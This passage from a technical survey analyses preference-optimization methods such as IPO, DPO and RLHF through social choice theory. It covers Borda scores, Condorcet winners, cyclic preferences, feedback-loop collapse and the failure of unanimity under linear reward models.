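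Goto and Nakada study a compromise that removes the responses with the lowest Borda scores and recomputes the scores for the rest. Here it removes c, and a then beats b. The procedure never removes the Condorcet winner because that response's score is above average. This also holds for weighted Borda scores, so one could in principle refit IPO after each removal. However, the procedure guarantees only that the Condorcet winner ranks first, and they prove that it violates consistency.

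### Average utility

The rankings do not determine which response makes voters better off on average. If the three voters value a, b and c at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other two value b, c and a at 1, 0.5 and 0, then b has an average utility of 0.94 and a has 0.60. With the same rankings but values of 1, 0.1 and 0 for the three and 1, 0.95 and 0.9 for the two, a has an average utility of 0.96 and b has 0.46.

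Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of what the method chooses. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each voter compares responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A parameter β, unrelated to IPO's 1/τ, sets how closely choices follow utilities. They prove that Borda's distortion is at most

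(β/2 · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)))²

for any μ, and at least about β when β is large. They also note that IPO, DPO and RLHF coincide without regularization, so these bounds apply to IPO as τ approaches zero.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lower the upper bound for the unweighted Borda count to β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). They prove the same upper bound for Copeland's rule, which always chooses the Condorcet winner, and nearly the same lower bound. If a voter picks the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. Borda's guarantee then improves from 5.5 to 4.7, the same as Copeland's.

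These are worst-case results, so they do not predict which rule does better on typical preferences. They also do not cover the five-voter example, because no pair is unanimous when β is finite. In the classical model, where voters always follow their utilities, Borda and Copeland both have unbounded distortion.

Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which keeping the model near a reference policy makes RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with β. The most popular of three responses dominates the comparisons but is almost absent from the reference policy, so training mainly chooses between the other two. Their scores depend on how each does against the popular response, and a tiny minority is enough to give the higher score to the one with far lower average utility. IPO orders responses by the same Borda scores, so the construction should work against it too, although Gölz and colleagues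 leave the distortion of other methods open.

### Losses that follow majorities

For someone who wants a to win, *Differential Voting* proposes two replacement losses. Its soft Copeland loss for one label is

−y · s(Δ) + (λ/2) · Δ²,

where Δ is the score difference, y is +1 or −1 depending on which response won, and s is an S-shaped curve bounded by −1 and 1. The curve rewards getting the order right but adds little once the difference is large, and the second term keeps the scores finite.

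The paper proves that the best Δ for a fixed pair has the sign of the majority preference. IPO and DPO also have this property, yet both put b first among the three responses. A second theorem shows that a score built from s approaches a count of wins minus losses, but the wins are those implied by a *given* set of scores. This theorem does not show that minimizing the loss ranks responses by the majority contests they win.

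With all three pairs weighted equally, whether a or b comes first depends on λ. When λ is large, the differences stay small, where s is nearly a straight line, so the loss is approximately least squares and b comes first. As λ approaches zero, minimizing the loss gives the ranking that agrees with the largest total of majority margins, which is Kemeny's rule, and a comes first. For s(Δ) = tanh(4(σ(Δ) − ½)), the switch occurs at λ ≈ 0.37.

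The soft Kemeny loss, σ(−yΔ/h), does have a theorem about whole rankings. As h approaches zero, the loss counts disagreements with the labels, and any tie-free limit of its minimizers is a Kemeny ranking. When a consistent majority order exists, that order has the fewest disagreements under any positive weights on the pairs, so uneven sampling doesn't change which ranking is best. But the theorem requires bounded scores, because the loss has no finite minimizer for a single pair with even a 51% majority. IPO was designed to avoid score gaps that grow without limit for unanimous pairs, and this loss produces them for nearly every pair. The loss is also not convex, so training can stop at a worse ranking.

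In the paper's synthetic experiments with five to nine responses, soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the logistic loss did. The logistic loss reportedly missed that ranking even when the preferences were transitive and generated from utilities. If preference shares rise with the difference in utility, the exact optimum of the logistic loss should give the Kemeny ranking in that case, so part of soft Kemeny's reported advantage may come from sampling or incomplete training.

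Other guarantees for whole rankings also rely on limits or explicit constraints. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a family of rules that satisfies pairwise majority consistency only as a parameter goes to infinity. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the loss with linear programs, and any feasible solution of the stricter program satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and the Condorcet criterion. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that majority consistency can fail under a broad class of convex losses, including the squared loss, when rewards are linear or polynomial.

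A simpler option is to keep IPO and train it on majority verdicts, as many pipelines already do. If the majorities form a consistent order, each response is then preferred to every lower-ranked one with probability 1. These preferences are strongly transitive, so by Theorem 8 IPO recovers the order under every μ. However, training on verdicts discards the size of each majority.

This guarantee concerns the majority among the people who labeled the pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority and Condorcet consistency when each comparison has a single evaluator. But that "majority" is one person's choice, which favors a over b only 60% of the time in the five-voter population. With three raters per pair, the majority favors a 64.8% of the time, and b still has the higher expected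 score under uniform sampling. With five raters, the majority favors a 68.3% of the time, just above the two-thirds that a needs to outscore b.

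## Cyclic preferences: what the regression cannot fit

Suppose response 1 beats response 2, response 2 beats response 3 and response 3 beats response 1, each with probability ½ + a. With uniform sampling, every response has the same Borda score:

(½ + (½ + a) + (½ − a))/3 = ½.

All of IPO's gaps are therefore zero, and training returns the reference policy unchanged, whatever the values of a and τ. Raters who flipped coins would produce the same model as raters with a strong cycle. The average training loss is also the same in both cases, 1/(4τ²), because each label misses its target by 1/(2τ) when every gap is zero. The cycle is visible only in the preference shares on each pair, which take many labels to estimate.

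### Scores, triangles and longer loops

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* shows how to split any set of margins, 2P − 1, into three parts:

- The gradient part consists of margins that are exact differences between scores.
- The curl part consists of cycles around triangles, meaning sets of three responses for which raters compared all three pairs.
- The harmonic part consists of cycles around longer loops that remain after the triangles have been accounted for.

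The curl of a triangle is the sum of the margins around it. Scores can fit all three margins only if the curl is zero. In the earlier example, where 80% prefer x to y, 60% prefer y to z and 70% prefer x to z, the curl is 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, the curl is 6a.

Four responses in a ring, each beating the next, form a harmonic cycle if the two diagonal pairs have no labels. There are no triangles to check, yet no ranking agrees with all four comparisons. If raters also compare the diagonal pairs, every three responses form a triangle, and any inconsistency counts as curl. The harmonic part is always zero when every pair has labels.

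IPO's fitted gaps are the gradient part divided by 2τ. The other two parts drop out of the normal equations because their weighted margins sum to zero at each response. IPO can therefore learn the same policy from very different preferences. If 65% prefer x to y, 45% prefer y to z and 85% prefer x to z, the Borda scores under uniform sampling are still 0.667, 0.433 and 0.400. IPO produces the same policy as before, although a majority now prefers z to y.

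### How much one ranking leaves out

The three parts are orthogonal, so their weighted squared sizes add up to the weighted squared size of the data. In HodgeRank, the cyclicity ratio is the residual's share of this total, where the residual is the curl and harmonic parts together. The ratio is 0 when scores reproduce every margin and 1 for the rock-paper-scissors cycle. With equal weights, it is 0.10 for x, y and z, and 0.31 for the five voters in the example where IPO ranks the majority favorite second.

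The ratio can be above zero even when majorities don't form a cycle. A single voter who ranks six items consistently has a margin of 1 on every pair. No scores can match all these margins, so the ratio is 0.22. Noise also raises the ratio. Random labels on six items give about 0.67, because two thirds of the dimensions along which the margins can vary are cyclic.

The inventors tried the method on six Netflix films, using only pairs of ratings that the same customer gave in the same month. With binary comparisons, the kind of margin that IPO uses, the cyclicity ratio was 0.30, so one ranking accounted for about 70% of the squared margins. Average differences in star ratings gave 0.77, and ratios of star ratings gave 1.15. The last figure can't be right under the ratio's definition, because giving every film the same score would give a ratio of 1, and the best fit can't do worse than that.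 Perhaps the fit and the ratio used different weights, in which case the other two figures are only rough.

The curls also showed that the ranking was weakest between *October Sky*, which scored 0.111, and *Witness*, which scored 0.107. The cycles through this pair were up to four times as large as the fitted difference, and other ways of averaging the ratings put *Witness* first. The fitted difference is only 0.004, though, so even a weak cycle is enough to make the order doubtful.

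By contrast, the logarithms of exchange rates among seven currencies had no measurable residual, because a cycle would let a trader make money by exchanging currencies in a circle.

The paper suggests that when most of the residual is curl, the ranking is reliable for items far apart but not for close neighbors. In its example, food critics may have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all prefer the second group. Preferences can follow this pattern, but a large curl part doesn't show that they do. When every pair has labels, the whole residual is curl, even if the cycle runs through the first, middle and last items. Curl is "local" in the sense that its loops are short, not that the items in them are close in rank.

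### A ranking that comes from the sampling

Uneven sampling turns a pure cycle into a ranking. For any μ, the Borda scores are

B(1) = ½ + a(μ(2) − μ(3)),

B(2) = ½ + a(μ(3) − μ(1)),

B(3) = ½ + a(μ(1) − μ(2)).

A response's score rises with how often μ draws the response it beats and falls with how often μ draws the response that beats it. With a = 0.3 and μ = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), responses 1, 2 and 3 score 0.5, 0.425 and 0.575. Response 3 scores highest because it beats response 1, which μ draws most often. At τ = 0.1, with a uniform reference policy, the trained model produces the three responses 28%, 13% and 59% of the time. It produces response 3 more than four times as often as response 2, although 80% of people prefer response 2 to response 3. Other choices of μ can produce any of the six possible orders.

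With these weights the cyclicity ratio is 0.90, so the scores explain only a tenth of the squared margins. The residual reveals this poor fit, which can't be seen from the ranking alone.

### When the trained model supplies the next samples

If the new model generates the responses for the next round of labels, response 3 is oversampled, and response 2, which beats it, moves up. Over five rounds with a = 0.3, τ = 0.1 and the same uniform reference policy, the model's most common response is 3, then 2, 2, 1 and 3 again. In the fifth round, the model gives response 3 with 91% probability, although nobody's preferences have changed.

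Chen and colleagues study a general version of this loop. In each round, a share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed source π₀. The reference policy is a blend of the current model π_t and a fixed model π_ref, and α sets how closely it follows the current one. The update is

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α) · e^(B_t/τ),

where B_t holds the Borda scores against that round's samples. At α = 0 the reference never changes, and at α = 1 each round starts afresh from the latest model.

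For the rock-paper-scissors cycle with uniform π₀ and π_ref, the uniform policy is a fixed point. Chen and colleagues prove that it is unstable, with the policy oscillating around it instead of converging, when

α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1.

The condition determines whether a small deviation from uniform, measured in log-probabilities, grows. The refreshed reference carries over α times the deviation. The cycle adds a second deviation, aλ/(√3τ) times as long and at right angles to the first, because each response's gain depends on how common the other two are. By Pythagoras, the squared length is multiplied by the left side of the condition, so the deviation spirals outward if the left side exceeds 1.

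A second theorem guarantees convergence from any starting policy, for any preferences, when

α + (λ/(2τ)) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1.

The norm is the largest factor by which the matrix of values P(i,j) − ½ can stretch a vector. It grows with ordinary agreement as well as with cycles, and is above zero even for two responses, which can't form a cycle. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a measure of how cyclic the preferences are. For the three-response cycle, the norm equals √3·a. The table compares the two conditions for a = 0.3 when all samples come from the current model.

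| α | Convergence guaranteed | Uniform policy unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | τ > 0.26 | τ < 0.17 |
| 0.5 | τ > 0.52 | τ < 0.20 |
| 0.9 | τ > 2.6 | τ < 0.40 |
| 1 | never | always |

Between the two thresholds, small deviations die out, but the theorem doesn't cover large ones. The guarantee is very cautious when α is high.

### Collapse when preferences are consistent

Without cycles, the problem is instead that refreshing the reference weakens regularization, even if nobody changes τ. If the process settles, it settles on an IPO solution with τ(1 − α) in place of τ. For example, with two responses, 80% support for the first, τ = 1 and a uniform π_ref, a single round of IPO gives the first response 57% of the probability. With α = 0.9, repeated rounds end at 95%. With α = 1, they approach 100%, even if only 51% prefer the first response.

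Chen and colleagues prove the general result for strongly transitive preferences in which each response also does strictly better than the next against at least one opponent. At α = 1, the top response's probability approaches 1, and from some round onward the entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy is, falls every time. When α and λ are both below 1, the top response's probability eventually stays above

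1 − 1/(e^(λδ/(2τ(1−α))) − 1),

where δ is 1 − λ times the smallest difference between neighboring responses' Borda scores against π₀.

They conclude that more sampling from the current model also speeds concentration, but the bound is weak support for this. Its exponent contains λ(1 − λ), so the bound is uninformative when λ is 0 or close to 1. With two responses, λ has no effect because the gap between them doesn't depend on μ.

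### Simulations with HelpSteer scores

To test the loop on less artificial preferences, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset that scores individual responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with four responses each. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five attributes at random and set P(i,j) = σ(s(i) − s(j)), where s is the score on that attribute, so a one-point lead always means that 73% prefer the higher-scoring response.

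This gave 118 cyclic instances, 4,924 strongly transitive ones, and 2,455 others that were left out. The cycles come partly from the construction, since one pair may be judged on correctness and the next on verbosity. The 1.6% of instances with cycles is therefore not an estimate of how often people's preferences form cycles. The simulation applies the exact update to four probabilities, 3,000 times for each instance, without training a language model.

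On the cyclic instances, the oscillations grew larger on average as either α or λ/τ increased, though their size varied widely between instances. In one example, the policy converged at moderate settings and oscillated when either parameter rose. The paper lists α = 0.9 and λ/τ = 0.4 as one of the oscillating settings, but small deviations would die out at those values for that example's matrix, so 0.4 is probably a misprint for 4.0.

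On the strongly transitive instances, raising α or λ/τ drove the final entropy close to zero. When λ varied separately, however, more sampling from the current model slightly raised the final entropy. The main causes of collapse in these simulations were a small τ and a reference that followed the model. The same patterns appeared with each preference probability estimated from only five simulated labels. DPO also oscillated and collapsed, but α had little effect on the size of its oscillations.

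### Online IPO and its equilibrium

Online IPO takes the feedback loop further by drawing both responses from the model at every training step, while a separate preference model supplies the labels. The gradient treats the sampled responses as given, so training doesn't try to lower the loss by changing which pairs come up. Calandriello and colleagues show that the gradient is zero exactly when

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(P(y,π)/τ),

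where P(y,π) is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from π. This is IPO's usual solution with the model as its own source of opponents.

The equation also describes the equilibrium of a two-player game, where neither player can gain by switching policies. Each player chooses a policy, and its payoff is the probability that its response beats the opponent's, minus τ times its own KL divergence from the reference policy, plus τ times the opponent's divergence. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that online IPO's expected gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of self-play, in which a policy improves its payoff against a copy of itself.

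The proof identifies where training can stop but doesn't show that training gets there. The loop that Chen and colleagues study has the same fixed point when α = 0 and λ = 1, but it can circle that point forever. Smaller steps help. Suppose each round moves the log-probabilities only a fraction η of the way to the new IPO solution. This is equivalent to setting α to 1 − η and replacing τ with τ/η in their update. For the cycle with a = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, full rounds (η = 1) oscillate, but small deviations from the fixed point die out when η is below ½. Online IPO also moves gradually, because it changes the opponents after every gradient step instead of first fitting each batch of samples completely.

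Calandriello and colleagues tested online IPO on article summaries with a 770-million-parameter model, and used another language model, PaLM 2, to judge the results. Online IPO won 61% of comparisons with online DPO and 79% with a standard reinforcement-learning baseline. They take this as a sign that online IPO is closer to the equilibrium. Beating a few other methods is only indirect evidence of that, and the experiment didn't test for cycles.

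### How the equilibrium differs from a Borda ranking

The two methods give nearly opposite answers for the five voters, most of whom prefer a to b, when the reference policy is uniform and τ = 0.1.

| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO with uniform sampling | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| Online IPO at equilibrium | 64% | 31% | 5% |

At the equilibrium, c is a rare opponent, so b's unanimous win over c adds little to b's score. Online IPO in effect arrives at a μ that puts the majority winner first, but only if τ is below about 0.43. Stronger regularization keeps c common enough for b to lead.

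Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, trained a small language model on the same five rankings, with colors as the responses. With RLHF, the model produced the equivalent of b almost every time. With a self-play method used to approximate the maximal lottery, which is the equilibrium without the KL penalty, it produced the equivalent of a. On a three-way cycle, self-play gave each color about a third of the probability, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary color.

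The Smith set is the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside it. Without ties, it contains either a single response or several that form a cycle. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier proof that the equilibrium without a KL penalty gives probability only to responses in the Smith set. If the set has several members, the equilibrium gives probability to at least two of them.

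They also show that a payoff Ψ(P) that is continuous at ½ has this property if and only if Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) whenever t < ½. Both the identity, which IPO uses, and the log-odds, which DPO uses, meet these conditions, so this difference between the methods doesn't affect the property. The first condition can fail in practice because some preference models give probabilities for "i beats j" and "j beats i" that don't sum to one. With a KL penalty, every response the reference policy can produce keeps some probability, so the guarantee holds only approximately, and only when τ is small.

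Even in a pure cycle, the equilibrium and the Borda scores lead to different policies when the reference is uneven. Suppose the reference policy produces the three responses 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. IPO with uniform sampling keeps these probabilities unchanged. With a = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities are about 50%, 16% and 34%, and they approach one third each as τ falls to zero.

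IPO and the equilibrium can disagree about which response is best in a lopsided cycle. Suppose 55% prefer response 1 to 2, 90% prefer 2 to 3, and 60% prefer 3 to 1. Under uniform sampling the Borda scores are 0.48, 0.62 and 0.40, so IPO ranks response 2 first. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 73%, 18% and 9%. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the *other two*, which is hard to interpret as a measure of quality. The mixture's appeal is that no response beats it more than half the time, whereas a model that always gave response 2 would lose to response 1. But response 2 wins 67.5% of its comparisons with the other two on average, and response 1 wins only 47.5%, so the Borda choice seems easier to defend when a user will see only one answer.

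## Responses described by shared features: unanimity can fail even with complete data

So far, every response has had its own free score. In the simplest model with shared features, each response i has a fixed feature vector x(i), and its score is θ·x(i), the sum of its features multiplied by learned weights θ. IPO can then score b above a even if every voter prefers a to b, every pair has labels and all pairs count equally. The proof of unanimity for free scores no longer applies because a linear model may be unable to produce the Borda scores.

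### The regression with linear scores

The gap between two responses is now θ·(x(i) − x(j)). In units of 1/(2τ), IPO minimizes

Σ w(i,j) · (θ·(x(i) − x(j)) − (2P(i,j) − 1))².

This is ordinary least squares without an intercept, with feature differences as the explanatory variables and margins as the outcomes. The tabular model is the special case in which each response has its own feature.

Under independent sampling, the regression has a simpler description. With free scores, the best fit is 2B(i) − 1, the Borda score in these units. The errors of that fit average to zero over each response's opponents, so they are uncorrelated with the gaps that any set of scores produces. The loss therefore splits into the cyclic part of the preferences plus

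Σ μ(i)μ(j) · (linear gap − Borda gap)².

The features affect only this second part. IPO in effect regresses the Borda scores on the features, with an intercept, weighting each response i by μ(i). The fitted scores are as close on average to the Borda scores as the features allow, but they can still rank individual pairs in the wrong order.

### One voter and five responses

In this example, five responses have two features each: A = (0,0), B = (1,0), C = (2,0), D = (10,0) and E = (0,1). A single voter has utility x + 0.5y and so ranks them D, C, B, E, A. All ten pairs have equal weight and a target of 1. The least-squares weights are about (0.120, −0.112). The table compares the resulting scores, shifted to average zero, with the free scores from the same data.

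| Response | Voter's utility | Free score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| C | 2 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| B | 1 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| E | 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| A | 0 | −0.80 | −0.29 |

E scores 0.11 below A, although the only voter prefers E and said so in a direct comparison.

The cause is D. With a weight of 1 on x, B would lead A by exactly the target, but D would lead A by 10, and the squared loss penalizes that overshoot heavily. The four pairs that include D account for 97% of the sum of squared x-differences, so they largely determine the weight on x and shrink it to about 0.12. B and C then lead E by much less than 1. Making the weight on y negative widens both leads but worsens the fit for one pair, E over A. The best weight on y is negative whenever the weight on x is below 2/13 (about 0.154).

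The regression on Borda scores shows the same thing. Only E has a nonzero y, so the model can match E's Borda score exactly. The fitted scores of the other four must lie on a straight line in x. D's x is so far from the others' that D flattens the line, which then passes well above A's Borda score.

If D were at (3,0), the weights would be (0.52, 0.28), and all five responses would be in the right order. The reversal appears once D moves beyond about x = 6.2. Moving D changes no votes, since the voter ranks D first either way.

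As in the example with uneven pair weights, a logistic loss can fit this voter's order perfectly, but only if the scores keep growing, here with weights (t, t/2) for ever larger t. Gradient descent from zero still ranks E below A at first, because its first step is in the direction of the summed differences, (44, −2).

Hollender and Kraiczy give a one-voter example in which the logistic loss fails because θ must have length 1. They explain that long or common differences have the most influence over how this limited length is divided among the weights. IPO needs no explicit limit because its penalty for overshooting keeps the weights small.

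### When voters disagree

Disagreement among voters can make the logistic loss fail even with no limit on the weights. Ge and colleagues study this in a setting they call linear social choice. Each voter ranks the responses by a linear utility, and the rule must also output a linear score, which rules out many rankings. If three responses lie on a line in feature space, for example, a linear score can produce only two of the six possible orders. Their majority axiom therefore applies only when some θ can produce the majority ranking. The unanimity axiom needs no such condition, because each voter's own ranking comes from a linear score and respects every unanimous preference.

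They prove that minimizing a convex loss fails both axioms if the loss can go below its value at a tie and is either nondecreasing or strictly convex. The loss is a function of t, the loser's score minus the winner's. In these units, IPO's loss is (t + 1)², which is strictly convex, equals 1 at a tie and is 0 at t = −1. The theorem therefore covers IPO even though its loss isn't monotone.

Their construction uses three responses and a near-copy of each, but one near-copy is enough. Let a = (2,1), b = (1,1), c = (0,0) and c′ = (−0.02, 0.01). Two voters have utility weights (1,3) and rank the responses a, b, c′, c. A third has weights (−1,0) and ranks them c′, c, b, a. All three prefer c′ to c. With equal weight on all six pairs, IPO's fitted weights are about (0.149, 0.111), which put c′ below c by about 0.002. If each response had its own free score, c′ would lead c by 0.5. The Bradley–Terry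 fit, about (0.32, 0.22), also puts c above c′. Both methods also fail the majority axiom, because two of the three voters share a complete ranking that a linear score can produce, and neither fit produces it.

The voters' disagreement about a and b keeps the weights finite, and the comparisons with a and b mostly determine them. The difference between c and c′ is so short that even a unanimous vote on it has little influence. (The published proof gives the majority voters weights of (1,1), with which they would prefer c to c′. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* notes that the proof has an incorrect but correctable θ, and a larger second weight, as here, fixes it.)

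A gap of 0.002 between two nearly identical responses would hardly matter in practice. The five-response example is more worrying, because E and A are as far apart as A and B. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that unanimity is rare when the voters are many raters but can occur when they are a few written principles. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a violation of unanimity means that a response better on all three gets the lower reward.

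### Polynomials and neural networks

A more flexible score corrects the whole order in the five-response example. With x² as a third feature, A's fitted score falls from −0.29 to −0.76, which puts it below E, whose score stays at −0.40.

But Theorem 1 of Hollender and Kraiczy shows that, for polynomial scores of any fixed degree, some set of responses and three voters make the fit violate both unanimity and majority consistency. The theorem applies to any loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at a tie. IPO's loss, (t + 1)², meets these conditions because it is strictly convex, never falls below zero and has slope 2 at t = 0. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, require the same slope condition of preference losses in general, but the slope is negative in their notation because they measure the winner's score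 minus the loser's.

The proof extends the near-copy idea. Two of the three voters care only about the first feature and one only about the second, and they disagree on every pair except c₀ and c₁. The construction proceeds as follows:

- Put c₀ and c₁ at the same point. The loss then has a unique set of best scores for all the responses.
- Place the other responses so that the simple function −x − y reproduces those scores exactly. For degree k, put k + 1 responses on each of k parallel lines. No other polynomial of degree k then gives the same scores.
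- Move c₀ slightly, to (δ,δ). Every voter now prefers c₀ to c₁. By continuity, the best polynomial stays close to −x − y, which gives c₀ the lower score.

This takes k(k + 1) + 2 responses, or 112 for degree 10.

The theorem fixes the polynomial's degree before choosing the responses, so it shows that no degree chosen in advance is safe for all datasets. Extra flexibility can still help on a given dataset. For any finite set of distinct responses, a polynomial of high enough degree can produce any scores. IPO then gives the tabular result and respects unanimity among consistent voters under independent sampling.

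Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can similarly fail in neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. IPO's loss also meets the conditions of this result. They conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers of fixed architecture.

Richer features may also have a drawback, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. The paper splits the excess logistic loss into information that the features discard and inconsistency that they reveal. In its example, three responses form a cycle with two-thirds majorities. One binary feature can't distinguish the first response from the third, while two features separate all three and expose the whole cycle. However, a model can always leave extra features unused, so its best possible loss is never higher than with fewer features unless something else restricts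 the scores. For IPO under independent sampling, the cyclic part of the loss is the same whatever the features are. Additional features bring the scores closer to the Borda scores on average, though not on every pair. In the five-response example, a model with x alone would tie E and A, and adding y turns the tie into a reversal.

### Evenly spread comparisons

Another approach keeps the linear score and changes the comparisons. A linear voter's choice between two responses depends only on the direction of their feature difference. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore extend unanimity to all directions, including those with no labels. If every voter prefers moving in some direction, the score must increase in that direction.

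They prove that this holds when differences have equal length and are spread uniformly over all directions, and at least two voters point in different directions. Their theorem requires a convex loss that never decreases as t grows. IPO's loss decreases until t = −1, because it penalizes a winner that leads by more than the target, so the theorem doesn't cover IPO.

For the squared loss, a direct calculation is possible. Let q be a difference of length 1 in n dimensions, and describe each voter by a unit vector v. The voter prefers the half of all directions with v·q > 0, and each such comparison has the loss

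(θ·q − 1)² = (θ·q)² − 2θ·q + 1.

Averaging over that half takes two facts. Because the directions are uniform, (θ·q)² averages to |θ|²/n. The average of q itself points along v, since the sideways parts cancel. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove the second fact by a rotation argument. In the notation here, the average is κv, with

κ = Γ(n/2) / (√π · Γ((n + 1)/2)),

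where Γ is the gamma function. In two dimensions κ is 2/π, and in high dimensions it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging over voters as well, and writing v̄ for the mean of their unit vectors, gives the loss

|θ|²/n − 2κ θ·v̄ + 1.

The minimum is at

θ = nκ v̄.

The fitted direction is thus the sum of the voters' unit vectors. If every voter prefers direction q, every v·q is positive, so the sum's dot product with q is also positive and IPO respects unanimity. The sum can be zero only when the voters share no preferred direction, and then there is no unanimous preference to respect. Unlike the theorem for nondecreasing losses, this result also holds for a single voter.

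*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* notes that the average voter vector maximizes average utility, and proves that one comparison per voter is enough to identify it. So with evenly spread comparisons, IPO recovers the average-utility ranking, which Borda scores don't do in general. This assumes every voter's utility vector has length 1, which treats all voters as caring equally strongly. One comparison per voter also can't always show how voters are divided. If half the voters' vectors point one way and half point the opposite way, every comparison is tied and IPO leaves the reference policy unchanged, whichever axis divides the voters. Two comparisons per voter would reveal the axis.

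*The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations* (2015) studies the underlying problem more broadly. It analyzes linear models fitted to measurements that may record only a sign, as win–lose labels do, and treats the mismatch between model and measurements as noise that shrinks as the number of measurements grows.

The result is sensitive to the lengths of the feature differences. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate unanimity when directions are uniform but lengths trace an ellipse. Their proof uses two nearly opposite voters, for whom the logistic fit is close to the least-squares one, so IPO also violates unanimity in their example. IPO can fail even with a single voter. If the voter weighs both features equally and vertical differences are 10% longer than horizontal ones, the fitted direction is off by about one degree, which reverses only comparisons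 in which the voter is almost indifferent.

### Majorities under even coverage

Covering all directions evenly doesn't guarantee majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy consider a majority of voters at (1,0) and a minority at (0,1). To agree with the majority in every direction, θ must point exactly along (1,0). They prove that for some minority share just below one half, the fitted θ points elsewhere. This theorem also assumes a nondecreasing loss, so it doesn't cover IPO. For IPO, the formula above gives a fitted direction of (1 − p, p), where p is the minority's share, so IPO fails majority consistency for every minority share above zero.

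With a 60–40 split, the direction is (0.6, 0.4). If one response is 1 better than another on the first feature and 2 worse on the second, the majority prefers it, but IPO scores it lower by an amount proportional to 0.2. IPO's ranking differs from the majority's on about 19% of all comparison directions.

Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is desirable here. It requires the output to jump from one group's direction to the other's when p crosses one half, with no compromise in between. Their doubt seems well founded if the voters are principles, because a 51% weight on helpfulness shouldn't make harmlessness irrelevant.

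### Repairing the data or the loss

The simplest change to the data, suggested by Hollender and Kraiczy, is to divide each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. For IPO, this is equivalent to making each pair's target proportional to the length of its difference and dividing the pair's weight by the length squared. D's margin over A can then be ten times B's margin over A without any penalty. In the five-response example, the learned feature weights become about (1.10, 0.49), close to the voter's own ratio, and the order is correct.

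Equal lengths don't guarantee unanimity if the directions are unbalanced. Suppose a voter with weights (1, 0.5) labels equal numbers of comparisons in the directions (1,0) and (1,−1)/√2. IPO fits both targets exactly with weights of about (1, −0.41), which gives the second feature a negative weight even though the voter likes it. That weight becomes positive only if comparisons in the direction (0,1) make up more than about 6% of the labels.

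Hollender and Kraiczy propose checking for such imbalances with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the differences vary most, and then reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. They leave open how many comparisons this would take. The number could be large, because text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, and the differences between a model's responses may never point along some of them.

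Changing the loss can also help. The one-sided squared loss, which stops penalizing a winner once it reaches the target, is zero for the single voter at weights (2,1). Tang and colleagues listed it as the truncated quadratic loss and knew of no preference-training method that used it. The uniform-direction theorem covers this loss because it is nondecreasing, but so does the impossibility theorem of Ge and colleagues, so it can still violate unanimity on other data when voters disagree.

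Training IPO on majority verdicts doesn't solve the problem either. With free scores, it recovers any consistent majority order. But the single voter's labels are already majority verdicts, and the linear fit still puts E and A in the wrong order. Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority verdicts does guarantee majority consistency when the loss is nondecreasing, as the one-sided loss is. However, they also show that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority violates unanimity on some profile, because such a rule can't distinguish a unanimous vote from a narrow one.

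### Replacing the loss with constraints

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It scores each response by its number of majority wins (its Copeland score) and fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it chooses the highest-scoring response for which some θ can still produce the ranking so far while respecting every unanimous preference. A linear program checks each candidate, so the number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses. The rule uses only the unanimous preferences and which response each majority prefers. It assumes that some linear score respects all the unanimous preferences. If none does, the rule can't fill even the first position.

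*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* removes this assumption by adding an adjustable correction, called slack, to each response's linear score. A linear program finds the smallest total slack that lets the preferred response lead by a chosen margin in every unanimous pair, and in every majority pair that remains after dropping enough of them to break any cycles. For the single voter, with weights between −1 and 1, no slack is needed at margins up to 0.5, and every solution has the correct order.

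New responses have no slack, so only the linear part is useful for scoring them. Minimizing slack can make that part worse. In one of the paper's examples, the program's linear score reverses four of a voter's six preferences, while changing its sign would reverse only two. A second version of the program therefore also penalizes the linear part for each margin it fails to meet.

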